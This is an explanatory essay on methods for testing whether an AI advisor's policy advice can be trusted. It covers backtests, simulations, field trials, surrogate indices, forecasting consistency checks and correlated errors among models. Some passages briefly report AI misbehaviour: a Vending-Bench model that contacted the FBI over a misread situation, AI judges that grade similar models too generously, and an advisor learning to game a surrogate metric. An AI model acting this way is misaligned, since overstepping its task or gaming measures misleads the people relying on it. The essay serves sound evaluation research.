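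Researchers have also tested date-limited models on programming and stock picking. Given a few examples, versions of talkie wrote some correct computer programs, nearly all one line long. Kelly and colleagues used theirs to pick stocks based on financial news, and the portfolios did almost as well in backtests as those from models trained on later text. Nobody seems to have published a test of a date-limited model's strategic advice. A good result would support trust in that small model, but the minister wants to know whether to trust a far more capable one trained on text up to last year.

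### Only one history

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman raised the further objection that large events are connected and we have only one history of them. Better data would not remove this problem. An AI system can learn from forecasts about a million workers' lives next year, because what happens to one worker is mostly independent of what happens to the others. But if developers take a model whose data ends in 2002 and train it on whether there was a recession in 2008, they also change its answers about unemployment and health in those years. If they train a model whose data ends in 1900 on the discovery of quantum mechanics, they partly reveal whether nuclear weapons will exist.

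Go-playing systems became superhuman by learning from millions of separate games. Shulman thought that a brilliant, unbiased AI would forecast the economy much better than today's economists, but not nearly as well as one that could study billions of planets with different economies. A backtest with 10,000 questions about the twentieth century may cover only a few dozen independent large events.

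Shulman proposed using the past to check methods rather than to train on. Developers would build up an AI system's reasoning in areas where data are plentiful and find rules of reasoning that work there, such as asking whether an argument would still be convincing if the political sides were swapped. They would then have a model trained only on old data follow those rules, and see whether it does well on the big historical questions. He wanted the rules to be few and simple, since a long enough list could contain the answers.

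Comparing two methods takes far fewer examples than training a model does. Suppose there were eight large, independent turning points since 1900, and one method gave each actual outcome a 40% chance while another gave it 20%. Together, the eight outcomes would favour the first method by 2⁸, or 256 to 1, though eight examples are too few to train a model.

But researchers can't keep reusing the same eight cases. A method that guesses yes or no at random has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right. If researchers try 100 such methods, there is about a 32% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. Choosing that method would amount to training on history. Researchers would have to settle on a method before seeing its results, and publish failures as well as successes.

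Hindsight can also influence the rules, because the people who write them know how the twentieth century went. Someone may write "take steady exponential trends seriously" because they know what happened to computer chips, and the rule will then look excellent in a test that includes computer chips. Taking rules only from the data-rich areas, as Shulman proposed, reduces this problem, but people still choose which of those rules to test on history.

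A rule that helps a small model trained only on text up to 1930 may not help a large current model. Researchers could test the rule on date-limited models of several sizes. If it improved all of them by a similar amount, it would probably help a larger model too, though this result wouldn't show how good the larger model's advice is.

### Simulated crises and businesses

A simulation can supply the extra histories that the real world lacks. It can also run the same situation with and without a delay, a comparison the minister can never see. Forecasts inside a simulation resolve immediately, so *Is Capability a Liability?* could compare models over seven time spans without years of waiting. Researchers have used simulated or invented situations in foreign policy, military crises and business.

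The simplest tests ask models for recommendations without playing out the results. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 400 expert-written scenarios covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Some models, including Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend less forceful action for China and Russia than for the US and Britain. All seven models are now old, but the results show that the choice of model can change the advice. Because the scenarios have no correct answers, the benchmark can't be used to determine which model was right.

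War games allow models to be compared with people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts work in teams through a fictional crisis between the US and China, and had language models play the same crisis. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When a model simulated the discussion within a team, the imaginary members agreed with one another far too easily. Telling the model that they were all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. These results are a good reason not to use those models as stand-ins for people. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the models' advice, because the experts may be wrong and nobody knows the best move in a fictional crisis.

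Business simulations have a clear score, which is money. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave AI models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for months of simulated time, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, the model misread a delivery date, treated its business as closed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. An average over many runs hides these failures, which matter to a government because it gets only one run.

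### From the simulator to the real world

Success in a simulation shows skill under the rules its designers wrote. Suppose a simulated government chooses between delaying an AI system and releasing it. Delaying gains 10 points if a rival country also delays and loses 5 if it doesn't, while releasing scores zero. If the designers give the rival a 50% chance of matching a delay, an advisor that always recommends delay gains 2.5 points a game on average. If they set that chance at 20%, the same advisor loses 2 points a game on average. A million games would show precisely which advice is better in each version, but not how likely the real rival is to match a delay.

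Designers can guard against mistakes in a simulation by changing its rules and checking whether the advice still works. An advisor that does well both when the rival matches a delay 50% of the time and when it does so 20% of the time must be responding to evidence about the rival, which is more useful than always recommending delay. However, this protects designers only against mistakes in the rules that they thought to vary.

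A stronger test would compare the simulation with reality. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it had a later Claude model run a small, real shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold some goods for less than it had paid for them. Simulated customers who can only accept or refuse the listed price would not have exposed this weakness.

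One shop can show that skill failed to carry over from simulation to real tasks, but showing that it does carry over would take more advisors. Researchers could rank several advisors in a simulation, then rank them again by results on similar real tasks. If the two rankings were unrelated, six advisors would have only a 1 in 720 chance of appearing in the same order in both. A close match would therefore be good evidence that skill carries over for that kind of task. It would be less useful for a decision on delaying AI, because there are no real results to rank advisors by.

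Researchers could also test whether a simulation predicts the effects of past policies. Kelly and colleagues suggest using date-limited models to simulate how a population would respond to a policy, given only what people knew at the time. Moving to Opportunity would suit this test because Chetty and colleagues first presented the earnings gains for younger children in 2015, so the training data of a model with a 2014 cutoff shouldn't include them. Researchers could have the model simulate the families who received vouchers and check whether the younger children later earn more and the teenagers don't. Today's date-limited models are probably too weak to do this well. A single success could also be luck, so a convincing test would need dozens of randomised experiments whose results came out after the model's cutoff.

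## Trials with results within months

Some advice produces a measurable result within months. A shop owner who cuts her prices can see by the end of the quarter what happened to her profits. There are also enough shop owners to run a randomised trial of how access to an AI advisor affects their businesses.

### An AI advisor for small businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind, run with 640 small-business owners in Kenya from May to November 2023. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food joints, and the median owner was 26 and had been trading for a year. About half the owners got free, unlimited access through WhatsApp to a GPT-4 advisor, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others got a business guide, to separate the effect of the AI from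 the effect of receiving any help at all. Only one participant mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business.

The outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit. The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the advisor became available and four times in the two months afterwards. On average, access to the advisor raised the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.06 to 0.16. The average effect could be zero, but is unlikely to be as large as the 0.2 standard deviations in the minister's earlier example.

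The repeated surveys made that estimate more precise. With 320 people in each group and a single survey, the standard error would be √(2/320), or about 0.079 standard deviations. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.056, roughly what a single survey of twice as many people would give. A government with only a few hundred local offices could likewise measure each office every month.

The average hid a difference between stronger and weaker businesses, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. In the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners in the half that started weaker did nearly 10% worse because of the advisor, while those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. According to the appendix by Otis and colleagues, if the advisor had no effect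 on the stronger half, a gain or loss as large as theirs would still occur about 7% of the time. The equivalent figure for the difference between the halves is about 1%.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the weaker and stronger halves of the owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The weaker owners more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while the stronger ones chose ideas that suited their business. One cybercafe owner, for example, started renting out gaming accessories.

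So the trial tested the advisor together with the people who used it. A good result from a ministry with experienced officials wouldn't show that the same advisor is safe in one with less experienced officials. The minister also can't assume she belongs in the stronger half, because telling good suggestions from bad ones is the same novice/expert problem that made her want a record.

GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a newer model might make fewer harmful suggestions. The trial was fast for policy research. Its paper came out nine months after the first survey, at about the time GPT-4 lost the lead in Epoch AI's index. The index has recently had a new leader every seven weeks, and at that pace the lead would change five or six times during a trial of that length.

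### From small businesses to state policy

A 15% gain in a car wash's profit is weak evidence about how well an AI would advise on a treaty. The owner can reverse a bad price cut the next week. She can also gain by taking customers from the car wash down the road, which counts as a success in the trial even if the town as a whole is no better off. A government has to care about the total gain, and its rivals will respond to what it does.

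Even for the businesses, two months of profit is a proxy for long-term results. Cutting prices to win loyal customers would lower profit at first but might raise it a year later, and the trial would have counted advice to do this as bad.

Trials in public administration would be closer to what the minister needs. A government could give the advisor to half of its job centres or tax offices for a year and compare waiting times, complaints and costs. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes a boom in AI trials in the registries where economists announce planned studies, so more evidence is on the way. Data on how often officials use an advisor, or how highly they rate it, wouldn't replace such trials. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, points out in its *AI Evidence Playbook* that these data can't show whether a tool improves anyone's life.

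Good results across hundreds of job centres would justify relying on the advisor for advice on running job centres. They would also be some evidence that the advisor has good sense about institutions and people in general. But job centres make similar decisions many times a year under settled rules, whereas the minister is making a single decision about a technology with few precedents.

### Predicting what a trial will find

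Researchers can also test an advisor on other people's trials. They describe a planned experiment to an AI system, ask it to predict the results, and score the prediction when the results come out. This needs no new trial, and it can cover schools, health, wages and consumer behaviour at once.

Testing an advisor on randomised trials also avoids a problem with conditional forecasts of a pause on AI training, which mix the pause's effect with the effect of the alarming events that prompted it. In a randomised trial, only chance decides who gets the policy. An advisor that predicts the results of many such trials well has shown some skill at comparing actions, which is what a minister wants from it.

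A prediction can be right about an effect's direction, its rank among other effects, or its size. In this invented example, two forecasters predict how much four school programmes will change test scores, in standard deviations.

| Programme | True effect | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Text reminders to parents | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Grants for books | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
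| Mentoring | −0.03 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Average error | | 0.095 | 0.043 |

Forecaster A predicts the direction of every effect correctly and ranks the programmes perfectly, with a correlation of 1 between predictions and results, but each prediction is three times too large. Forecaster B's average error is less than half of A's, but B's predictions don't help a ministry choose between programmes. If a programme has to raise scores by 0.15 to justify its cost, a ministry that trusts A will waste money on tutoring.

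### From survey experiments to field trials

The best-known early test mainly measured how well a model could rank effects. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and about 105,000 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how people in each group would answer, then compared the simulated groups to predict each effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. But like forecaster A, the model overestimated the sizes of the effects.

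Those experiments mostly measured how people answered questions after reading something, which is very different from testing a policy. Simulated answers can also look realistic but give the wrong effect, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues in its title. Suppose 60% of real people support a tax whether or not they read a leaflet about it, and the simulation gives 62% without the leaflet and 65% with it. Both simulated figures are within five points of the real one, but the simulation shows the leaflet raising support by three points when its real effect is zero.

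Field experiments, which change something in people's ordinary lives, are a harder test. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) took 1,261 conclusions from 276 economics papers published between 2000 and 2024. For each one, a GPT model received a description of the experiment and chose among the true conclusion, its reverse, and a statement that there was no relationship. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 78% of the time.

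The 33% baseline for random guessing is probably too low. Published conclusions usually report some effect, so someone who never picked "no relationship" and guessed the direction would be right nearly half the time. Most of the results were also public before the model's training data ended in October 2023. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest on papers published in 2024, which is reassuring. But economists often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it, so some of those results may have been in the training data too.

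The errors were consistent. When Chen and colleagues asked for each prediction 20 times, the system was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. A minister who gets the same answer every time she asks a question therefore learns little about whether it is correct. The topic and tone of a conclusion explained less than 8% of the variation in accuracy, so she could not easily use them to tell which answers to doubt.

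### Trials with unpublished results

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best evidence so far, because the AI models had to predict the sizes of effects in results released after their training data ended. Economists often register a detailed plan before they run a trial. Vivalt had AI models write questions from those plans without seeing the results. One question was how much a set of pricing schemes would change the chance that a visitor to a shop buys something. Other model runs then forecast the answers without internet access. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them about randomised trials. The few exceptions included studies of school phone bans and of limits on buying sugary drinks with food assistance.

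The newest model in the test, GPT-6 Astra, could be scored only on papers released from May 2026 onwards, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. This table compares the model with a baseline that predicts the average effect found in the other papers.

| Method | Median error (standard deviations) | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
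| Average of other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

Always predicting zero gave an average squared error of 0.040. Part of every error comes from chance in the trial, which no forecaster could predict. Where Vivalt could subtract that part, Astra's squared error was 55% lower than the baseline's.

The model can predict what policies do, but an error of 0.05 matters because many useful policies have effects of about that size. Suppose a programme is worth its cost if its effect is at least 0.05. The ministry can be fairly comfortable going ahead without a trial if the model predicts 0.15, but it should run the trial if the model predicts 0.06.

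The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges tended to go with larger errors. A government could use the width of the range to decide which policies to test first.

Vivalt checked for leaked results more carefully than most people who run backtests. Vivalt screened out papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news reports, and asked the models whether they recalled any results. The models recalled none from the papers in the sample, but did recall some from papers already screened out. Each model still beat the baseline after Vivalt dropped up to half of the papers, starting with those the model had predicted best. Some leakage remains possible, but it probably isn't the main reason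 for the good scores.

The selection of questions is a bigger limitation. The models wrote 14,103 questions, but only about a tenth entered the main sample, mostly because the papers reported no matching number. The plans were also unusually detailed, and forecasts tended to be better where the plan was longer. Ministers usually give much less detail when they ask a question. Astra's score is based on only 21 papers, so a few unusual trials could change it noticeably, although leaving out any single paper made little difference.

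That study also doesn't compare AI directly with people. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied human predictions on 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite informative. Expertise in a field didn't make forecasters more accurate, and the more confident forecasters were slightly less accurate. Forecasters who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, so a record of predicting trials can identify skill, at least in people. Whether AI models would beat the best of those people on the same trials remains open.

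A government could build a stronger test from its own finished trials, since departments often have results they haven't released. Before publishing the results, a department could give the trial plans to several AI advisors, collect their predictions, and score them the same day. Officials could make predictions too. No training data could contain the unpublished results, and a new model could have a track record within its first week.

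That record would still cover only policies that someone could randomise, nearly all of which change something for some people while the rest of society carries on as before. A one-year delay of a powerful AI system would affect everyone at once, including rival companies and governments, so there would be no control group. An advisor that has predicted the effects of school phone bans very well deserves more trust about such a delay than one with no record, but nobody has measured how much more.

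### Estimating long-run effects early

Statisticians have long asked when an early measurement can stand in for a later outcome. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* connects this question to predicted results. An AI-generated response can replace a real one in an experiment if it captures everything about the change that matters for the outcome, an assumption that isn't needed with real responses.

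The same condition applies to a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement used to estimate a later result. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several of these into a *surrogate index*, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measurements and background facts about the people involved. If *S* stands for the early measurements, *X* for the background facts and *Y* for the long-run outcome, the index is

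$$\mu(S,X)=E[Y\mid S,X]$$

or the average long-run outcome among people with those early measurements and that background. Researchers estimate it from old data, where they already know *Y*. They then run a new trial, wait only for *S*, calculate the index for everyone, and compare the averages of the two groups.

Suppose old data show that people's employment rate over nine years is on average 15 percentage points plus 0.6 times their rate in the first eighteen months. In a new job-training trial, trainees work 50% of the time in those eighteen months and the control group works 40%. The index, or predicted nine-year rate, is 45% for the trainees and 39% for the controls, so the estimated long-run effect is six percentage points. Assuming that the early gain would last gives an estimate of ten points.

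Athey and colleagues tried the method on a real job-training experiment in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, so a government could have had its answer in a year and a half. The standard error was also 35% smaller than when the effect was estimated directly from the nine-year outcome, about the same improvement as having 2.4 times as many participants. The early estimate is more precise because it isn't affected by the many later events, such as illnesses and factory closures, that have nothing to do with the training.

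Companies face the same problem over shorter periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested an index on a newspaper's discounts for subscribers. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect on revenue were indistinguishable from those based on the full eighteen months. Choosing discounts by revenue from the first one to six months, without an index, was not detectably better than the newspaper's existing practice. This is a favourable case for an index, since a newspaper has many past subscribers to learn from and most of them probably behave much like future subscribers.

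### When early signs mislead

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out two main assumptions that the method needs beyond a properly randomised trial. *Surrogacy* means that once researchers know the early measurements and background facts, also knowing who got the policy would not help them predict the long-run outcome. The policy must therefore affect the long-run outcome only through those measurements. *Comparability* means that the relation between early measurements and long-run outcomes is the same in the new trial as in the old data.

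Surrogacy fails if the policy affects the outcome by a route that the early measurements don't capture. Training might lead to a certificate that employers reward only after five years, so employment data from the first eighteen months would miss its effect. In Moving to Opportunity, school results did not reveal the later gain in earnings. More early measurements help because each one can capture another route.

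But extra measurements won't necessarily fix confounding. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy can fail even if the policy works entirely through the early measurements, because something unseen may influence both those measurements and the long-run outcome. Motivated people, for instance, tend to find work early and keep working for years. If motivation accounts for most of the relation in the old data, an extra month of early work might add only a third as much to the long-run outcome as it appears to. The index in the example would still give six points when the true effect is two.

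The estimate can even have the wrong sign. For example, a change to an app may increase use at first but eventually drive some users away. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned about 1,500 such patients to a placebo or to encainide or flecainide, two drugs that had suppressed irregular beats well. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Irregular beats did go with a higher risk of death, and the drugs did reduce them, but the drugs also harmed the heart in ways that measuring the beats didn't capture.

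Using a surrogate to score or train an AI advisor would make such failures more likely. Suppose one training programme quickly puts people into jobs that last a year, while another starts slowly but leads to lasting careers. An index based on the first eighteen months may favour the quick programme. If developers reward an advisor for raising the index, it will learn to recommend programmes of that kind, and as it gets better at finding them, the index will become a worse predictor of long-term employment.

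### When society changes quickly

Comparability is hardest to defend when society is changing fast. The relation between early results and outcomes nine years later can be estimated only from people who started at least nine years ago. In October 2026, that means people who started by October 2017, five years before ChatGPT. If, in year three, AI takes over the jobs that a training programme leads to, the gains from the first eighteen months may be gone by year nine. The index would not reflect this, because the people in the old data kept their jobs.

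Researchers can reduce the problem by predicting outcomes over a shorter period. They can estimate how early results relate to outcomes two years later using people who joined a programme in 2024, and a government could check every few months whether that relation still held for the newest cases. But in an eighteen-month takeoff, nobody who joined a programme after the takeoff began would have a two-year result until it was over.

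For the one-year delay, the minister might try to build an index from past releases of AI systems. Her early measurements could include the number of serious flaws testers found in the first month, and the long-run outcome could be the harm each system caused within two years. The index might help her predict ordinary accidents. But the older systems were less capable, and none of them caused the catastrophe she is worried about, so she can't learn from their records which early measurements would come before one.

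## Checks that do not wait for outcomes

The minister can run some checks on her advisor without waiting for even early results. These checks use things she can get this week, such as the advisor's reasoning, its answers to related questions, and other forecasters' answers, so she can apply them to the one-year delay itself. But they all compare the advice with something other than the policy's actual outcome.

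### Probabilities that have to fit together

One check is whether the advisor's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Let *A* be the event that a rival company releases an equally powerful AI system within a year, and *B* the event that a serious AI accident happens in that year. The minister asks about them in separate conversations. The advisor gives *A* a 60% chance, gives *B* a 50% chance if *A* happens, and gives the two together a 40% chance. But the chance of both has to equal the chance of *A* times the chance of *B* given *A*:

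$$P(A)\times P(B\mid A)=0.6\times 0.5=0.3\neq 0.4$$

A gambler could use this error to win 10 cents from the advisor whatever happens. She sells the advisor a bet for 40 cents that pays $1 if the rival releases its system and there is an accident. She buys a bet from the advisor for 50 cents that pays $1 if there is an accident, with a refund if the rival releases nothing. She also pays the advisor 30 cents for a bet that pays 50 cents if the rival does release its system.

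At least one of the three numbers is wrong, but the check can't show which. The advisor could make them consistent by lowering the chance of both events to 30%, or by raising the chance of a release to 80%.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models on ten rules of this kind. They measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee in a market where her bets move the prices. A forecaster failed a test if that profit reached roughly what she could make from a forecast that gave the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. The minister's advisor narrowly fails by that standard.

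The researchers then checked whether the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate, using questions that resolved in mid-2024. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score for some of the rules. A high positive number means inconsistency was a good sign of inaccuracy.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
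| *A* and *B* together (the example above) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule in the minister's example was the best guide to forecasting accuracy on the platform questions and nearly the best on the others. It was also a better guide than general knowledge, since the models' error rates on a college-level exam correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38. One likely reason is that the rule is hard to satisfy by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, but it fails the rule about *A* and *B*, because half of 50% is 25%.

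The 0.92 probably overstates the relation, because Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and calculated many correlations. The models they tested are also old. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best at reasoning, failed more than half of the tests with opposites. Researchers have since trained a small model on forecasting questions, and it became more accurate and much more consistent about long-range events. This is encouraging because the check is most needed for long-range questions. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks that anyone can run now, on questions that resolve by 2028.

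Forcing an advisor to be consistent is much less useful than checking whether it is. In one study, adjusting a model's forecasts to fit certain rules made them more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. If developers train their advisors to pass these checks, the minister will learn less from a pass.

An advisor can also be consistent and badly wrong. Probabilities of 60%, 50% and 30% pass the test, and so do 10%, 10% and 1%, although the bad combination is thirty times as likely in the first set. Consistency does not prevent confusion between prediction and cause either. The forecasts in FutureSearch's example, 62% with a pause on AI training and 8% without one, can be consistent and still mislead a policymaker about what a pause does.

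### Predicting another group's answer

*Reciprocal scoring* judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of an outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer they come to the other team's median answer. If a forecaster expects the other team to be careful and honest, her best prediction of its answer is usually her own best estimate of the truth.

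Paying people to match each other can also reward laziness. In the researchers' example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They would win the same prize whether they all said zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if they all know that at least one of them will always do the work and all expect careful work to lead to the same answer.

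Karger and colleagues tested the method in a randomised experiment with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about three and a half weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by luck. The first two groups had almost the same median error, and both beat the control group. On a measure that covered the whole range each person gave, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. So the method can replace outcomes fairly well on short-range questions, at least when people know that the panel is good.

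The researchers also used it on a question much more like the minister's. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of thirteen policies or combinations of policies. They had to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately and that nothing else changed. Without these assumptions, masks could look harmful just because governments are more likely to order them when an epidemic is bad.

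The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Despite this agreement, their combined median forecast with no new policy was 280,000 deaths that year, and the real figure was about 379,000. Later studies supported some of the ranking, such as the low place for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But they found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy, though the orders studied were often less strict than the one the forecasters had considered.

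In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest extending the method to long-range scenarios, the quality of explanations, and ways of reducing risk. The minister could have two teams of AI advisors estimate the chance of a serious accident with and without the delay, and score each team on how well it predicts the other's estimates.

She would then have to worry about mistakes that both teams make. Suppose one forecaster finds good evidence that the risk is 40% but expects the other team to say 10%. She would expect a squared error of 0.09 if she said 40% and zero if she said 10%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to prevent this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5%. But 50 copies of one AI model might all find it or all miss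 it, in which case the chance of missing it stays near 90%.

### A later AI as the judge

Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, has suggested a variant in which the other group is a future AI system. Someone records a strategy today, and everyone agrees that in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator of the time will grade it on a numerical scale. Forecasters then predict the grade, and a government can use their predictions straight away. Instead of fixing a date, people could wait until an AI system is good enough to grade the strategy.

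A judge in 2036 would know how the intervening years went and might understand strategy far better than anyone does now. A forecaster who disagrees with the conventional view would have a reason to say so, because she would expect a wiser judge to agree with her. But the judge still couldn't observe what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. The minister would also be relying on a forecast of the judge's grades, when nobody has a record of predicting such grades and the judge is untested too.

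The later judge may also share today's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had models grade other models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each judge overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. An AI judge in 2036 should be more accurate than a 2026 advisor, so on this evidence it would tend to grade the advisor too generously. It would also have been trained on a decade of text that today's advisors helped to write.

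Researchers could test a small version now by having several companies' current models grade real policy recommendations from 2016, then comparing those grades with historians' grades. This would at least show whether today's AI judges can assess old strategies well, although the historians could be wrong too.

### Agreement among rival systems

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argued for trusting agreement among rival parties' AI systems by comparing it with agreement among scientists. Religions have many incompatible creation stories, yet scientists from all of them agree about when the dinosaurs lived. This argument is stronger than the idea that several opinions are better than one. A bystander may still be unable to tell whether the systems were honestly built, but an institution with enough expertise could find out by repeating the procedure.

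Rival parties are unlikely to share a political bias, but their AI systems can still make the same mistakes. There is now a good deal of evidence about how often different models make the same ones.

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picking. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better advisors may not be more independent.

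Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models can make the same error without working in similar ways. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by estimating how likely the other models were to choose each wrong answer. They tested 38 models, including recent ones, on ten benchmarks, and the models still shared more errors than chance would produce. But the excess was only about 14% of the largest possible, so different models are far from identical.

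They also found a way to pick advisors that differ more. They had the models answer open-ended questions, then compressed pairs of answers with a program like the ones that make zip files. If two models write with similar patterns, their answers compress better together. The pairs with the least similar patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers (0.086) as the most similar pairs (0.167). Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help by itself. The relation between different patterns and different mistakes was strongest on two sets of very difficult expert questions, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA-Diamond, which are a little closer to strategy than school mathematics is.

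Evidence from forecasting would be better than evidence from multiple-choice exams, but the error correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) doesn't show that models make similar forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 resolved yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At face value, three such advisors would count as about 1.2 independent ones. But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which raises the correlation. If two forecasters gave random, unrelated answers that varied around 50% by about ten percentage points, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96.

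Spiro also found that all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would have left much of the bias in place. Human forecasters seemed to have a similar pattern of errors across subjects before ChatGPT came out, which would make sense if the models learned it from human writing, but that comparison covers only five subjects.

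The same thing can happen without language models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams built forecasting models for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and officials combined the forecasts. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the combined forecast of cases had 66% of the error of a simple baseline, while the best single model had 67%. If the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated, the combined figure would have been about 3%. The models fell into a few families, and models in the same family often made almost identical errors.

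Some evidence also supports treating agreement between models as a sign that they are right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 exam questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of those cases, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. But someone could check these exam questions carefully afterwards, and agreement on strategy may only mean that every model was trained on writing by the same confident experts.

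Agreement among advisors probably does sometimes reflect a shared error, as when the top human and AI forecasters both kept underestimating AI progress. A minister who took their agreement as proof would have been misled about the subject that matters most for her decision. To measure the problem, she could give several advisors resolved questions that most experts got wrong and count how often the advisors were all wrong together. If they nearly always were, their agreement on the delay would mostly show that they follow expert opinion.

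Combining advisors that are both good and different can produce better forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found this on questions from the Metaculus AI Benchmark. Many leading models made highly correlated forecasts, so adding more of them to a combination helped little. Grok 4 improved the combinations more than most because its forecasts were less like the others'. Disagreement between advisors is also informative. If one party's system recommends the delay and another's opposes it, the minister knows that at least one is missing something, and she can ask both which of their assumptions differ.

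### Judging the reasoning

The minister could also examine how the advisor reached its recommendation, using the kind of tested rules of reasoning that Shulman proposed. One of his examples was a newspaper article that misleads readers using only true statements. It is hard to score how misleading an article is, but researchers can test whether its readers form false beliefs about something checkable, such as the government's figures for wheat production in Iowa. They could turn what they learn into written rules, and an AI system could then judge which of two answers follows a rule better, even when the question has no known answer.

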